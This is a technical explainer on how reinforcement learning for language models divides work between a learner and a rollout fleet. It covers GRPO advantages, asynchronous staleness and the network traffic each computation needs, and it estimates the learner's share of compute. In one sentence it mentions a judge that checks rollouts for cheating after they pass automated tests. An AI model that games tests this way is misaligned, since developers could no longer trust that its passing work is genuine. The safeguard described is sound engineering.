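# How Much of Reinforcement Learning Training Needs a Single High-Bandwidth Cluster

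## What the learner and the rollout fleet each do

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model produces many attempts, a check scores them, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the good ones more likely. RL follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, and developers now use RL to improve mathematical reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining uses existing text, but RL has to generate its text during training with the current version of the model, so the GPUs, the processors that do nearly all of the work, must both generate text and update the weights.

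Some of the GPUs form the rollout fleet, which runs the current model to produce rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls. The other GPUs form the learner, which many papers call the trainer. The learner uses finished rollouts to compute how each weight should change, then updates the weights.

### One update, step by step

Take a batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts for each, the example in Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries. One update then goes like this:

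1. A control program draws 64 prompts from a dataset, say mathematics problems. The dataset may hold the correct final answers, but it holds no worked solutions for the model to copy.
2. The rollout fleet generates eight rollouts for each prompt, 512 in all. The eight differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
3. A checker scores every rollout. In mathematics a program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, an isolated machine runs tests. Where no automatic check exists, a second model, the reward model or judge, gives the score.
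4. The control program compares each score with the others for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The learner runs the model forward over each rollout, which gives the probability of every token under the current weights, and then backward, which gives the gradient: the direction in which each weight should move.
6. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, moves every weight a little.
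7. The learner sends the new weights to the rollout fleet, and the loop starts again.

The fleet in step 2 and the learner in step 5 process the same text differently. When an engine (one running copy of the model, with the GPUs that hold it) receives a prompt, it first reads all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the engine stores intermediate results for those tokens in a KV cache to avoid rereading them. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives a cache size of 6.7 GB for a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 8,192 tokens. The chip does little arithmetic for each token it decodes but has to load the whole cache, so decode is limited by memory speed, whereas prefill is limited by arithmetic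 speed. The learner's forward pass resembles prefill because the rollout is already complete and the learner can process all of it at once.

### From scores to advantages

Most open models now train with some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect at each point in a rollout. PPO then compares the rollout with that prediction. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the average score of its group, so the learner trains one model instead of two.

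For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With four rollouts, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
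| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last row matters for compute use because when all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero. The group then provides no learning signal, even though the fleet has already used compute to generate it.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The effect is mild in the table, where a lone success gets 1.73 and a success that shares its group with another gets 1. A lone success among G rollouts gets √(G − 1), or about 7.9 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The numbers also depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The table divides by four inside the square root, and dividing by three would turn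 1.73 into 1.50.

The learner then applies the rollout's advantage to every token in it. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the weights in training to its probability under the weights that generated it. GRPO adjusts the weights to increase the product of ratio and advantage, so tokens from above-average rollouts become more probable and tokens from below-average rollouts become less probable. A clip limits the incentive to change these probabilities. With a clip of 0.2, there is no further gain from making a token more than 1.2 times as probable as it was. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drift from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Computing this penalty takes another forward pass over every rollout.

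### Which GPUs have to exchange data

Generation is easy to split across engines because attempts at a problem don't depend on one another. Each engine needs only the weights, a prompt and any tool replies. Even GRPO's group comparison needs only one score per rollout and can run wherever the scores are collected. Rollouts with many tool calls can be split up the same way, provided that each one stays on the engine that holds its KV cache. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on an open-source RL system, describes a router that sends every turn of a rollout to the same engine, since any other engine would have to prefill the whole history again.

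A large model does not fit on one GPU, though, so the GPUs inside a single engine exchange data for every token. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) used eight GPUs per engine for a 235-billion-parameter model and 64 for the larger GLM-5. A fleet can therefore be split into groups of roughly that size, and the groups can be anywhere.

The learner's GPUs all work on the same update, which for any sizeable model needs more memory than one GPU has. *Miles v0.1* counts 12 bytes per parameter for the optimizer's data alone. That comes to 384 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 GB. The usual solution is to store a slice of the weights on each GPU and have the GPUs assemble each layer just before they use it. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes the traffic this creates. In the forward pass, every GPU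 gathers a layer's full weights from the others, uses them, and deletes them before moving to the next layer. In the backward pass, the GPUs gather the weights again and also sum their gradients layer by layer. For the 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, each GPU receives about 64 GB in one forward pass. A 100-gigabit link carries that in about five seconds. A 1-gigabit link, which might join two rented sites, takes more than eight minutes, and a single update may contain several such passes.

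Another common arrangement, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic within each layer and moves intermediate results between GPUs before and after every block of the network. This communication is harder to overlap with computation. A GPU can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer, but it cannot start on a block until its inputs arrive. GPUs that depend on each other this way many times within one update are tightly coupled. Methods such as DiLoCo try to split a learner between sites, but an ordinary learner runs on one fast network.

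The fleet sends rollouts to the learner, and the learner sends new weights back. The rollouts are mostly small. At four bytes for each token's ID and four for its probability, a rollout of 32,000 tokens is about a quarter of a megabyte, and a batch of 512 is about 130 MB. In mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, and some runs also record which ones so that the learner can repeat the choice. *Miles v0.1* puts that record at roughly 60 MB for a 32,000-token rollout, or about 30 GB for the batch of 512, which is no longer a trivial amount to send. The weights are large in the plain version of the loop. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 GB must go to every engine for a model of only 8 billion parameters. But the rollouts and weights each cross between the learner and the fleet only once per update, not layer by layer.

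### Taking turns, or running at once

In synchronous training, the learner and the fleet take turns. The fleet generates a full batch with one version of the weights, the learner starts once the last rollout finishes, and the fleet resumes when the new weights arrive. A few long rollouts can therefore delay the whole batch. In the reasoning workloads in *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the longest one per cent of answers were more than ten times the median length. Adding GPUs does not shorten this wait, because each rollout is still generated one token at a time. It may also make the fleet less efficient, because a GPU decodes most efficiently with many rollouts in progress at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 rose almost linearly up to 128 simultaneous rollouts. When a fixed batch is spread over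 more GPUs, or when the short answers finish first, each GPU has too few rollouts in progress to decode efficiently.

In asynchronous training, the fleet and the learner don't take turns. The fleet generates continuously and puts finished rollouts in a buffer, and the learner takes a batch whenever the buffer holds enough for one. The drawback is staleness, the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights in training when the learner uses it. Piché and colleagues give the maximum as the time the longest rollout takes, divided by the time of one learner update, rounded up. If the longest rollouts take 20 minutes and the learner finishes an update every four, the oldest tokens in a batch come from weights five updates back. Delivery time adds to the rollout time in this calculation, so a slow link to a distant engine also makes its rollouts staler.

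System builders handle staleness in several ways and often combine them:

- *Motif 3* (2026), a model developer's technical report, describes a hard limit: the system tags every rollout with its weight version and discards any that is more than one update old.
- *PipelineRL* swaps new weights into an engine between one token and the next, so a long rollout starts under old weights and ends under newer ones. It then scales each rollout's contribution by the probability ratio, with a cap, to correct for the mismatch.
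- Hu and colleagues let each rollout finish under the weights it began with. Their fleet runs several versions side by side, up to a fixed number.

The amount of staleness a run can tolerate seems to depend on the method and the task. In the *PipelineRL* experiments, simulated training that alternated between generation and learning stayed stable when the learner made 32 updates per round of generation and diverged at 64. Chen and colleagues allowed 16 updates of lag. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of the student's own text, tolerates little lag according to *Train High, Ship Low* (2026). Too much lag can therefore harm training, but a lag of a few updates looks tolerable for ordinary RL.

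Sources disagree on how widely asynchronous training has been adopted. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most large-scale RL for language models is still synchronous. Four months earlier, Hugging Face called asynchronous training the dominant approach at scale, and *ReFlow* (2026) says it is changing from an optimization into a practical requirement. The first claim relies on a 2022 citation, from before long reasoning rollouts were common, so the other two are probably closer to the truth for large runs.

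### One pool of GPUs, or two

The learner and the fleet can also share hardware. In a colocated setup, the same GPUs generate for a while, clear their memory and then train. This needs fewer GPUs, and the weights hardly have to move, but generation and training can never overlap. The alternative is to use separate pools, where one set of GPUs only generates and another only trains. Asynchronous training depends on separate pools. *Miles v0.1* will not start a fully asynchronous run on shared GPUs, and every library in Hugging Face's survey that actually overlaps generation and training uses separate pools.

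Putting the learner and the rollout fleet in separate pools does not by itself allow them to be far apart. If they still take turns, the fleet sits idle while new weights are in transit, and *RollArt* (2025) points out that this idle time grows with the size of the model. Synchronous training with separate pools therefore favours keeping both in the same building. Under asynchronous training, the fleet keeps generating with the old weights during the transfer, so the transfer causes staleness instead of idle time.

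That only works if the transfer finishes in reasonable time. Ruan and colleagues timed the full weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 1.3 seconds over a 100-gigabit link and 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit link, in a setup where generating a batch took 45 seconds. The slower transfer would hold up training even if the engines ran one update behind. But one RL update changes only around one per cent of the weights at the precision the engines use, so the learner can send just the changes. On that model this cut the transfer 79-fold, with no loss of information. The same method works for much larger models. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that the changes to a model of about a trillion parameters compressed to a handful of gigabytes per update. Its learner uploaded them to ordinary cloud storage, and engines in the United States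 and Europe downloaded them with no direct connection to the training cluster. A year earlier, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) had used relay servers to pass weights to volunteers' machines in *INTELLECT-2*, the first globally distributed RL run of a 32-billion-parameter model.

A developer can therefore put the rollout fleet almost anywhere with a tolerable internet connection, while the learner, as usually built, has to stay on one fast network. Scattering the fleet hardly shrinks the largest site if the learner needs most of the run's GPUs, but if the learner needs only a small share, the largest site can hold far fewer GPUs than the whole run uses. That matters to engineers short of power at one location and to regulators who look for big clusters. What fraction of the compute must stay on one fast network, and what changes that fraction?

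## Deciding which computations need the fast network

Every learner computes gradients, but many also do other work, such as recomputing the probabilities of tokens the fleet has already generated, running a reference model, scoring answers or running a teacher. All of this takes up GPUs on the fast network, even if it doesn't need to be there. Whether a computation needs the fast network depends on how many bytes it exchanges per token and how often it has to stop and wait for them within one update. The example here is again a batch of 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, or about 16 million tokens.

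### The gradient pass

Learners need a fast network for the forward and backward passes that produce the gradient. Each way of dividing a large model among GPUs creates its own kind of network traffic.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) is the layer-by-layer gathering of weights described earlier. Its traffic depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of text. If a GPU processes 32,000 tokens in a forward pass, the 64 GB it receives for a 32-billion-parameter model comes to 2 MB per token. The backward pass, with its gradients, brings the total to around 6 MB per token.

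Jaghouar and colleagues' INTELLECT-2 run illustrates why the frequency of data transfers matters. They sent 62 GB of new weights to volunteers' machines over the internet, which took 14 minutes on average. This was practical once per batch of 4,096 rollouts. But inside the learner, which used FSDP, each GPU receives about the same amount of data in every forward pass, and a batch of that size can take many passes.

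Gathering whole layers takes too much memory for the largest models. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, an account of training GLM-5 with the company's open-source RL software, puts a single layer at about 40 GB, based on 800 billion parameters at four bytes each, divided among 78 layers. A GPU that fetches the next layer while computing the current one would need 80 GB, more than half the memory of the H200 GPUs in that run. Expert parallelism avoids this in mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU in a group keeps some of the experts (the sub-networks), and tokens are sent to the GPUs holding the experts they need. With a group of eight, a GPU has to gather only about 5 GB per layer, since experts make up most of the layer. That is still far too much for an ordinary internet link. At 1 gigabit per second, 5 GB takes 40 seconds, so a forward pass through 78 layers would take 52 minutes, while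 Prime Intellect completes a whole update in under five.

Sending tokens to experts also creates traffic, which grows with the amount of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 23 billion. Beam represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, and 49 of its 52 layers send the token to eight of 256 experts. At two bytes per number, each of those layers sends up to 82 KB out and 82 KB back per token, for a total of up to about 8 MB in a forward pass. The backward pass sends the same amount.

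In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and RL, Beam's GPUs ran at 13.7 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, or about 0.46 milliseconds per token. Sending those 16 MB takes 0.02 milliseconds inside one of Beam's racks and 0.32 milliseconds over the 400-gigabit network between racks. A 1-gigabit link would take 128 milliseconds, nearly 300 times as long as the computation. Reflection AI therefore lines up its expert groups with rack boundaries. Prime Intellect saw the same effect on a smaller scale. The standard exchange routine slowed sharply once an expert group spanned more than one eight-GPU machine, and specialised software worked much better in that case.

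More bandwidth alone would not fix this over long distances. A layer cannot start until the tokens have come back from the previous layer's experts, so one forward and backward pass through Beam needs 98 round trips. At 50 milliseconds each, a plausible figure between distant sites, the GPUs would spend about five seconds per pass waiting for signals to travel.

Long rollouts require a further split. From about 131,000 tokens upwards, according to Prime Intellect, the intermediate results of the computation take more memory than the weights, so context parallelism gives each GPU one stretch of the rollout. Attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, then needs data from every stretch. There are a few ways to supply it:

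- In the Ulysses method, the GPUs swap data before attention so that each one holds the whole rollout for some of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), and swap back afterwards.
- In ring attention, each GPU keeps its own stretch, and the GPUs pass around the keys and values, the data about earlier tokens that later tokens look up.
- GLM-5 has a sparse form of attention that fits neither method. There the GPUs gather all the keys and values once per attention layer.

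With Beam's dimensions, the two Ulysses swaps would move up to 29 KB per token in each layer, or about 1.5 MB per token in a forward pass. That is less than the expert traffic, but every layer has to wait for both.

The optimizer step requires GPUs to exchange almost no data. Each GPU already holds the finished gradient for its own slice of the weights and can update that slice alone. If the run limits the overall size of the gradient, the GPUs also need to sum one number from each GPU. The step has to run where the gradients are, since running it elsewhere would mean moving a full-sized gradient. It also takes little compute. At roughly a dozen operations per weight, one step for Beam needs about six trillion operations, while computing the gradient for 16 million tokens needs more than two million trillion.

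A learner may also hold several complete copies of the model, each working on different rollouts. These copies are the most loosely connected parts of the learner because they only need to sum their gradients once per update. That exchange is still large for Beam, about 1 TB at two bytes per weight.

### What one more forward pass costs

Reflection AI counts training at six operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes four because it does a computation of that size twice, once to find the gradient of the weights and once to find the signal for the layer below. The forward pass is therefore a third of the total.

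This count leaves out activation recomputation, which saves memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but for long rollouts these take too much memory, so the learner discards them and recomputes them when needed. Beam's pretraining didn't use recomputation, but its RL training on long rollouts recomputes everything, and INTELLECT-2 also recomputed. Computing the gradient then takes as much compute as four forward passes instead of three.

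A computation that needs only a forward pass can run on any engine that holds the right weights. An engine's GPUs have to be close together, but the engine can be far from the learner if it sends back little data.

### Recomputed log-probabilities

To compute GRPO's ratio, the learner needs each token's probability under the weights that generated it. The engine already computes this probability when it picks the token, and can send it along in four more bytes. Systems store it as a log-probability.

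Jaghouar and colleagues computed log-probabilities on the training cluster, using the weights it held at the start of the optimization step, because the ones from their inference engines were numerically unstable. Those engines ran vLLM, a widely used inference program. Recomputing the log-probabilities requires an extra forward pass over every rollout, which adds a quarter to the compute of a gradient pass that already recomputes activations. The training stage of *RollArt* also computes log-probabilities alongside its gradients.

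A run can skip the extra pass if the learner takes only one optimizer step per batch, because the forward half of the gradient pass already gives the probabilities under the starting weights. INTELLECT-2 took eight steps per batch, on 512 rollouts each, so from the second step on the weights had changed and the forward half no longer gave those probabilities. The extra pass could also run on a remote engine that uses the trainer's own software. For the example batch, the engine would return about 66 MB, but it would first need the latest weights, so it is simpler to run the pass on the learner.

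The other remedy is to make the engine's arithmetic match the trainer's. For Beam, both sides run the most sensitive parts of the model in 32-bit numbers. The engine also records which experts each token used and the set of candidate tokens it sampled from, and the trainer reuses both records. Reflection AI measured the remaining gap with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Right after a restart, when the rollouts came from the current weights, the gap was 0.000087 per token. In normal asynchronous running, the median was 0.00022. The remaining numerical mismatch is thus smaller than the difference caused by staleness, and engine log-probabilities of this quality look usable.

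Reusing expert choices increases traffic from the fleet. Beam's expert choices come to 392 numbers per token, about a hundred times the size of the log-probability even at one byte each. Prime Intellect, which found that reusing expert choices cut the mismatch about tenfold, reports that the records can reach tens of gigabits per second in large deployments. A single run of the size it describes, with 256 rollouts of 131,000 tokens every five minutes, would average under 2 gigabits per second at the record size that *Miles v0.1* gives, so the higher rates probably come from larger fleets or from engines that resend the record on every turn. Either way, a distant fleet needs a much faster connection for a mixture-of-experts model whose trainer reuses expert choices than for a model without experts.

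### Reference and value models

The reference model is easier to move. GRPO's usual estimate of the drift penalty needs only the probability of each token the policy wrote, so the reference model receives token IDs and returns one log-probability for each. The example batch requires sending 66 MB in each direction, which takes about half a second on a 1-gigabit link. The reference model is also frozen, so a remote engine loads its weights only once. The engine can start on each rollout as soon as that rollout is complete.

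Even so, developers often run it in the learner. In the system of Hu and colleagues, the trainer computes rewards and reference values in a separate stage before each round of training. *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) puts even more into the training engine. For every rollout, its method needs logits (the raw scores that become next-token probabilities) from the current model, the previous version and the reference model. The training engine holds all three models, divides them among its GPUs in the same way and computes their logits together, so it doesn't have to allocate and schedule GPUs for each model separately. But the learner then does the work of five forward passes per token instead of three, and it needs memory for two more copies of the weights. Neither additional pass has to run in the learner, because each returns only one number per token.

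PPO's value model is harder to move because it is also trained. It predicts the reward at each token, which takes one forward pass, and then trains on its errors, which takes a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. If it is as large as the main model, the learner's work rises from the equivalent of three forward passes per token to seven. The value model has the same internal traffic as any learner, so it needs a fast network of its own. It doesn't need to share one with the main learner, because the two exchange only tokens, rewards and one prediction per token. In principle, a PPO run could put its two learners at different sites. The question seldom comes up because GRPO, which has no value model, is so common.

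### The teacher in on-policy distillation

Reflection AI merged two specialist models into the final Beam, one trained for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for safety and conversation. It used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text generated by the student. For each rollout, the system picks one of the specialists as the teacher, which processes the student's text in a single forward pass.

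There are two ways to compare the teacher with the student. The sampled-token version uses only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student wrote, so it needs no more data than a reference model does. The full-vocabulary version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Reflection AI chose the full-vocabulary version because its student samples only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 99 per cent of the probability, and the sampled-token version would never compare the models on the remaining tokens.

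Beam has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so at two bytes per score, the teacher's scores for one position in the text take up about 304 KB. The teacher computes these scores in its last step by multiplying a hidden state, the 5,120 numbers that represent the current token, by a large matrix called the output head. The teacher servers send only the hidden state, about 10 KB, and the trainer does the multiplication to get the same scores.

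| What the teacher returns | Per token | Example batch | Over 1 gigabit per second | Over 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One log-probability | 4 bytes | 66 MB | 0.5 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| Hidden state | 10 KB | 168 GB | 22 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 304 KB | 5 TB | 11 hours | 7 minutes |

The comparison belongs in the learner because it needs the student's scores under the current weights, and the gradient has to flow back through those scores. The learner keeps a frozen copy of each teacher's output head, about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight, and processes the rollouts in blocks because the scores for a whole batch would not fit in memory. Rebuilding the teacher's scores adds about one per cent to the arithmetic of the gradient pass. In Reflection AI's tests, the full comparison took roughly as long as the sampled-token version.

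The teacher's forward pass can therefore run outside the learner, but it needs a fast link if it returns hidden states. Beam's distillation used 4,096 rollouts per step, eight times the example batch. At 32,000 tokens each, those rollouts would produce 1.3 TB of hidden states per step, which would take nearly two minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link. Running the teacher in another building is practical, but on volunteers' home connections it would have to return one log-probability per token instead of hidden states.

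### What the extra passes add to the learner

The table below counts the work per token in forward passes, assuming that every extra model is the same size as the model being trained. The last column is for learners that recompute activations.

| What runs in the learner | Forward passes | With activation recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pass alone | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient pass, with a remote teacher that sends hidden states | 3.03 | 4.03 |
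| Gradient pass and recomputed log-probabilities | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient pass and reference model | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient pass and a teacher in the learner | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient pass, previous version and reference model, as in Lu and Luo | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient pass and value model (PPO) | 7 | 9 |

One extra forward pass increases the learner's work by a third, or by a quarter if the learner already recomputes activations. Lu and Luo do recompute them, so their two extra passes increase the learner's work by half. Moving a pass to a remote engine doesn't reduce the run's total compute, but it does reduce the work that needs the fast network, which determines how widely the run can spread.

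These are counts of arithmetic operations, and GPU time may not be proportional to them. A learner runs at a fraction of its peak speed, and that fraction varies with the length of the text. Reflection AI measured 13.7 per cent of peak speed in midtraining at 32,000 tokens and 7.7 per cent at 512,000.

### Judges, sandboxes and engines

A judge is among the easiest computations to move off the fast network, because it sends back only a score and its weights stay fixed for the run. Beam's judge was a separate service that scaled independently of the learner. It looked for cheating in rollouts that had already passed the automatic tests and could veto the pass. On programming tasks, it saw only the final code change from each rollout.

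A judge is also a poor fit for dedicated GPUs, because scoring comes in bursts. In a programming run that *RollArt* profiled, four GPUs reserved for a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged only 7.4 per cent use. In a later mathematics test, *RollArt* moved the reward model to a shared service that adds and removes GPUs on demand. Use of the reward GPUs rose from 6 to 88 per cent, and the time to generate a batch fell from 158 seconds to 77. The shorter time owes much to the four freed GPUs, which doubled the size of the rollout fleet while the service supplied the judge's compute from elsewhere. Network overhead was small. The largest request was 5.2 MB, and the delay averaged 0.01 seconds per call, with a worst case of 2.1 seconds.

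Sandboxes, the isolated machines that run code and other tools, mostly need ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Their messages are small, at most 2.7 MB in *RollArt*'s tests, with an average delay of 0.02 seconds per call. Even if distance raised the delay to a tenth of a second per call, it would add up to only ten seconds over a rollout with 100 tool calls, which is short compared with Beam's median rollout of about 12 minutes. Reflection AI spread its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in four regions and two clouds, because a single cluster's control software could not create them fast enough.

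Starting a sandbox can take far longer than exchanging messages with it. Each sandbox must first load an image, a package with the task's software and files, and in the production runs behind *RollArt* a slow start could take hundreds of seconds. Placing sandboxes near stored copies of their images therefore helps more than placing them near the GPUs. Beam's system tries to send repeated attempts at a task to the same clusters so that they can reuse the images. For simple code, a run may not need separate sandboxes. In INTELLECT-2, the engines' own machines ran the tests and sent back the result.

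INTELLECT-2 also had to check the rollouts it received, because anyone could contribute machines. Each volunteer's engine stored a fingerprint of its hidden states every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about one per cent. Separate, trusted machines then ran a forward pass over a sample of the rollouts and compared the results with the fingerprints. Jaghouar and colleagues report that verification was up to 100 times faster than generation and usually finished within a minute. This check is another forward pass that can run outside the learner.

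The GPUs within each engine are tightly coupled, and engines that hand work to each other benefit from being close, but none of this traffic involves the learner. For large mixture-of-experts models, Prime Intellect recommends spreading the experts over 32 GPUs or more, which then exchange tokens in every layer. Hu and colleagues' production system used groups of 128 processors, and the slowest processor in a group held up the rest. Some fleets also use separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and Hu and colleagues move unfinished rollouts between engines. Both require sending the KV cache, which is often tens of gigabytes for long rollouts on large mixture-of-experts models.

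Sorted by the connection they need, the computations in the loop are as follows.

| Connection | Computation | What crosses, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Must be tightly coupled | Forward and backward passes | Weights, gradients or token states, in every layer |
| Must be tightly coupled | Optimizer step | One number per GPU, but it needs the gradients in place |
| Must be tightly coupled | Value model's training (PPO) | The same as the main gradient pass, though it can be on its own network |
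| Must be tightly coupled | Generation inside one engine | Token states in every layer, within a group of up to about 128 processors |
| Conveniently near | Full-vocabulary comparison with a teacher | 304 KB per token, so it runs inside the learner |
| Conveniently near | Teacher that returns hidden states | 10 KB per token, once per rollout |
| Conveniently near | Recomputed log-probabilities | 4 bytes per token, but the latest weights before each batch |
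| Can be anywhere | Reference model, or a teacher that returns log-probabilities | 4 bytes per token, once per rollout |
| Can be anywhere | Reward model or judge | A few megabytes at most, and one score per rollout |
| Can be anywhere | Sandboxes | Up to a few megabytes per tool call |
| Can be anywhere | Separate engines of the rollout fleet | Finished rollouts, and new weights once per update |

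## Calculating the learner's share of compute

The gradient pass has to stay on the fast network, together with whatever else a developer leaves in the learner. The learner's share of a run can be small or large, depending on what is counted. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) gives detailed timings for a run that trained a coding agent on 32 GPUs. The learner had 25 per cent of the GPUs and used about 20 per cent of the busy GPU time, but it did a larger share of the arithmetic. That share was 86 per cent if the fleet's work includes only the tokens it generated, and perhaps about half if it also includes reading prompts and tool replies.

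Let L be the number of learner GPUs and R the number of rollout GPUs. One iteration, from one weight update to the next, lasts D seconds. The learner works for W of those seconds and waits for rollouts during the rest.

- The allocated share is L / (L + R). It counts every GPU, busy or not.
- The busy share is L·W / (L·W + R·D). It leaves out the time the learner spends waiting.
- The FLOP share is the learner's fraction of all the arithmetic in the run. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition.

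The busy share counts the rollout fleet as working all the time, which is reasonable when the fleet is slower than the learner, as it was in Yao and He's run. If the learner is slower, the fleet sometimes has to stop, and its idle time should also be subtracted from R·D.

### Why GPU time and arithmetic disagree

Training on one token takes six operations per parameter, a rule that Reflection AI uses and EleutherAI's *transformer math* also gives. Activation recomputation raises this to eight. Generating one token takes two, because it needs only a forward pass. If the learner trains once on every token the fleet generates, and no other compute is used, the learner does three quarters of the arithmetic, or four fifths with recomputation.

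A developer who split the GPUs in that proportion would leave most of the learner idle, because memory speed limits decoding and leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. An engine must read the weights and the KV cache for every token. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, which would limit each rollout to about 42 tokens per second.

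Suppose that memory contains a 13-billion-parameter model (26 GB at two bytes per weight) and eight rollouts of 8,192 tokens, each with the 6.7 GB cache mentioned earlier. The GPU writes eight tokens in 24 milliseconds, which takes about 0.2 trillion operations. *RollArt* lists a peak speed of nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second for the closely related H800. At that speed the GPU could have done about 24 trillion operations in the same time, so decoding uses less than one per cent of its arithmetic capacity. A learner uses much more of it. Chen and colleagues measured 10.5 per cent of peak for the learner in their 235-billion-parameter run, in line with Reflection AI's figures for Beam.

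Larger batches and speculative decoding both make decoding more efficient, but neither brings it close to the efficiency of a learner. Larger batches help because each read of the weights serves more rollouts. In one worked example in *How To Scale Your Model*, the chips would need a batch of 240 to make good use of their arithmetic capacity, and small groups of chips lack the memory for it. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost.

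### The split that keeps both sides busy

The balance between the two sides follows from a formula that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-DTA*, give for the throughput of an asynchronous run. Suppose a cluster of N GPUs could train on T_train tokens per second if every GPU belonged to the learner, or generate T_roll tokens per second if every GPU belonged to the fleet. With N_train GPUs in the learner and N_roll in the fleet,

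throughput = min(T_train × N_train / N, T_roll × N_roll / N)

The run goes at the speed of its slower side. Call the learner's fraction of the GPUs f. Adding learner GPUs raises the first term, f × T_train, and lowers the second, (1 − f) × T_roll. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, so

f × T_train = (1 − f) × T_roll, which gives f = T_roll / (T_train + T_roll)

A cluster that could train four times as fast as it could generate should give the learner one fifth of its GPUs. With this split, neither the learner nor the generators wait, so the learner's share of the GPUs equals its share of busy GPU time.

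Zhang and colleagues also measured throughput at every possible split of eight H800 GPUs, so the formula can be tested. The table below uses their results for an 8-billion-parameter model in AReaL, an open-source RL system. One learner GPU trained on 5,100 tokens per second and one rollout GPU supplied 14,500. The two middle columns show each rate multiplied by the number of GPUs in that role.

| Learner GPUs | Learner could train (thousand tokens/s) | Fleet could supply (thousand tokens/s) | Measured (thousand tokens/s) |
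|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 101.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 87.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 72.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 58.0 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 20.5 |
| 6 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 35.7 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

The formula puts the learner's best share at 74 per cent of the cluster, or 5.9 GPUs, and the best measured split gave it six. The same calculation finds the best split in two of the other three sweeps and misses by one GPU in the third. It predicts speed less accurately. At the balance point, the run reached only 78 per cent of the predicted throughput, probably because neither side speeds up in exact proportion to its GPUs and because, when neither has slack, small delays on one side hold up the other.

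A learner share of 74 per cent is unusually high. These rollouts share most of their text, which the fleet cached but the learner processed again for every rollout. When Zhang and colleagues changed the learner to process shared text only once, the best split gave the learner three GPUs instead of six.

*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning the split of GPUs between the learner and rollout generation raised throughput by a factor of 1.57 to 1.68 over a uniform allocation. Its scheduler also rules out any plan in which the learner is slower than rollout generation, because finished rollouts would pile up and go stale, and the whole fleet would have to stop until the learner caught up. A learner that waits a little wastes fewer GPUs, so a careful developer will usually make the learner slightly larger than the balance requires.

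A run in which the same GPUs alternate between training and generation gives both rates directly, since the whole cluster does each in turn. *RollArt* breaks down the step time of an 8-billion-parameter coding run on 32 H800 GPUs. Training took 23 per cent of the time, generation took 54 per cent, and starting and running sandboxes took most of the rest. If those GPUs did alternate, as the breakdown suggests, the balanced learner would have 30 per cent of them, or 23 per cent if sandbox time holds up the fleet as much as generation does.

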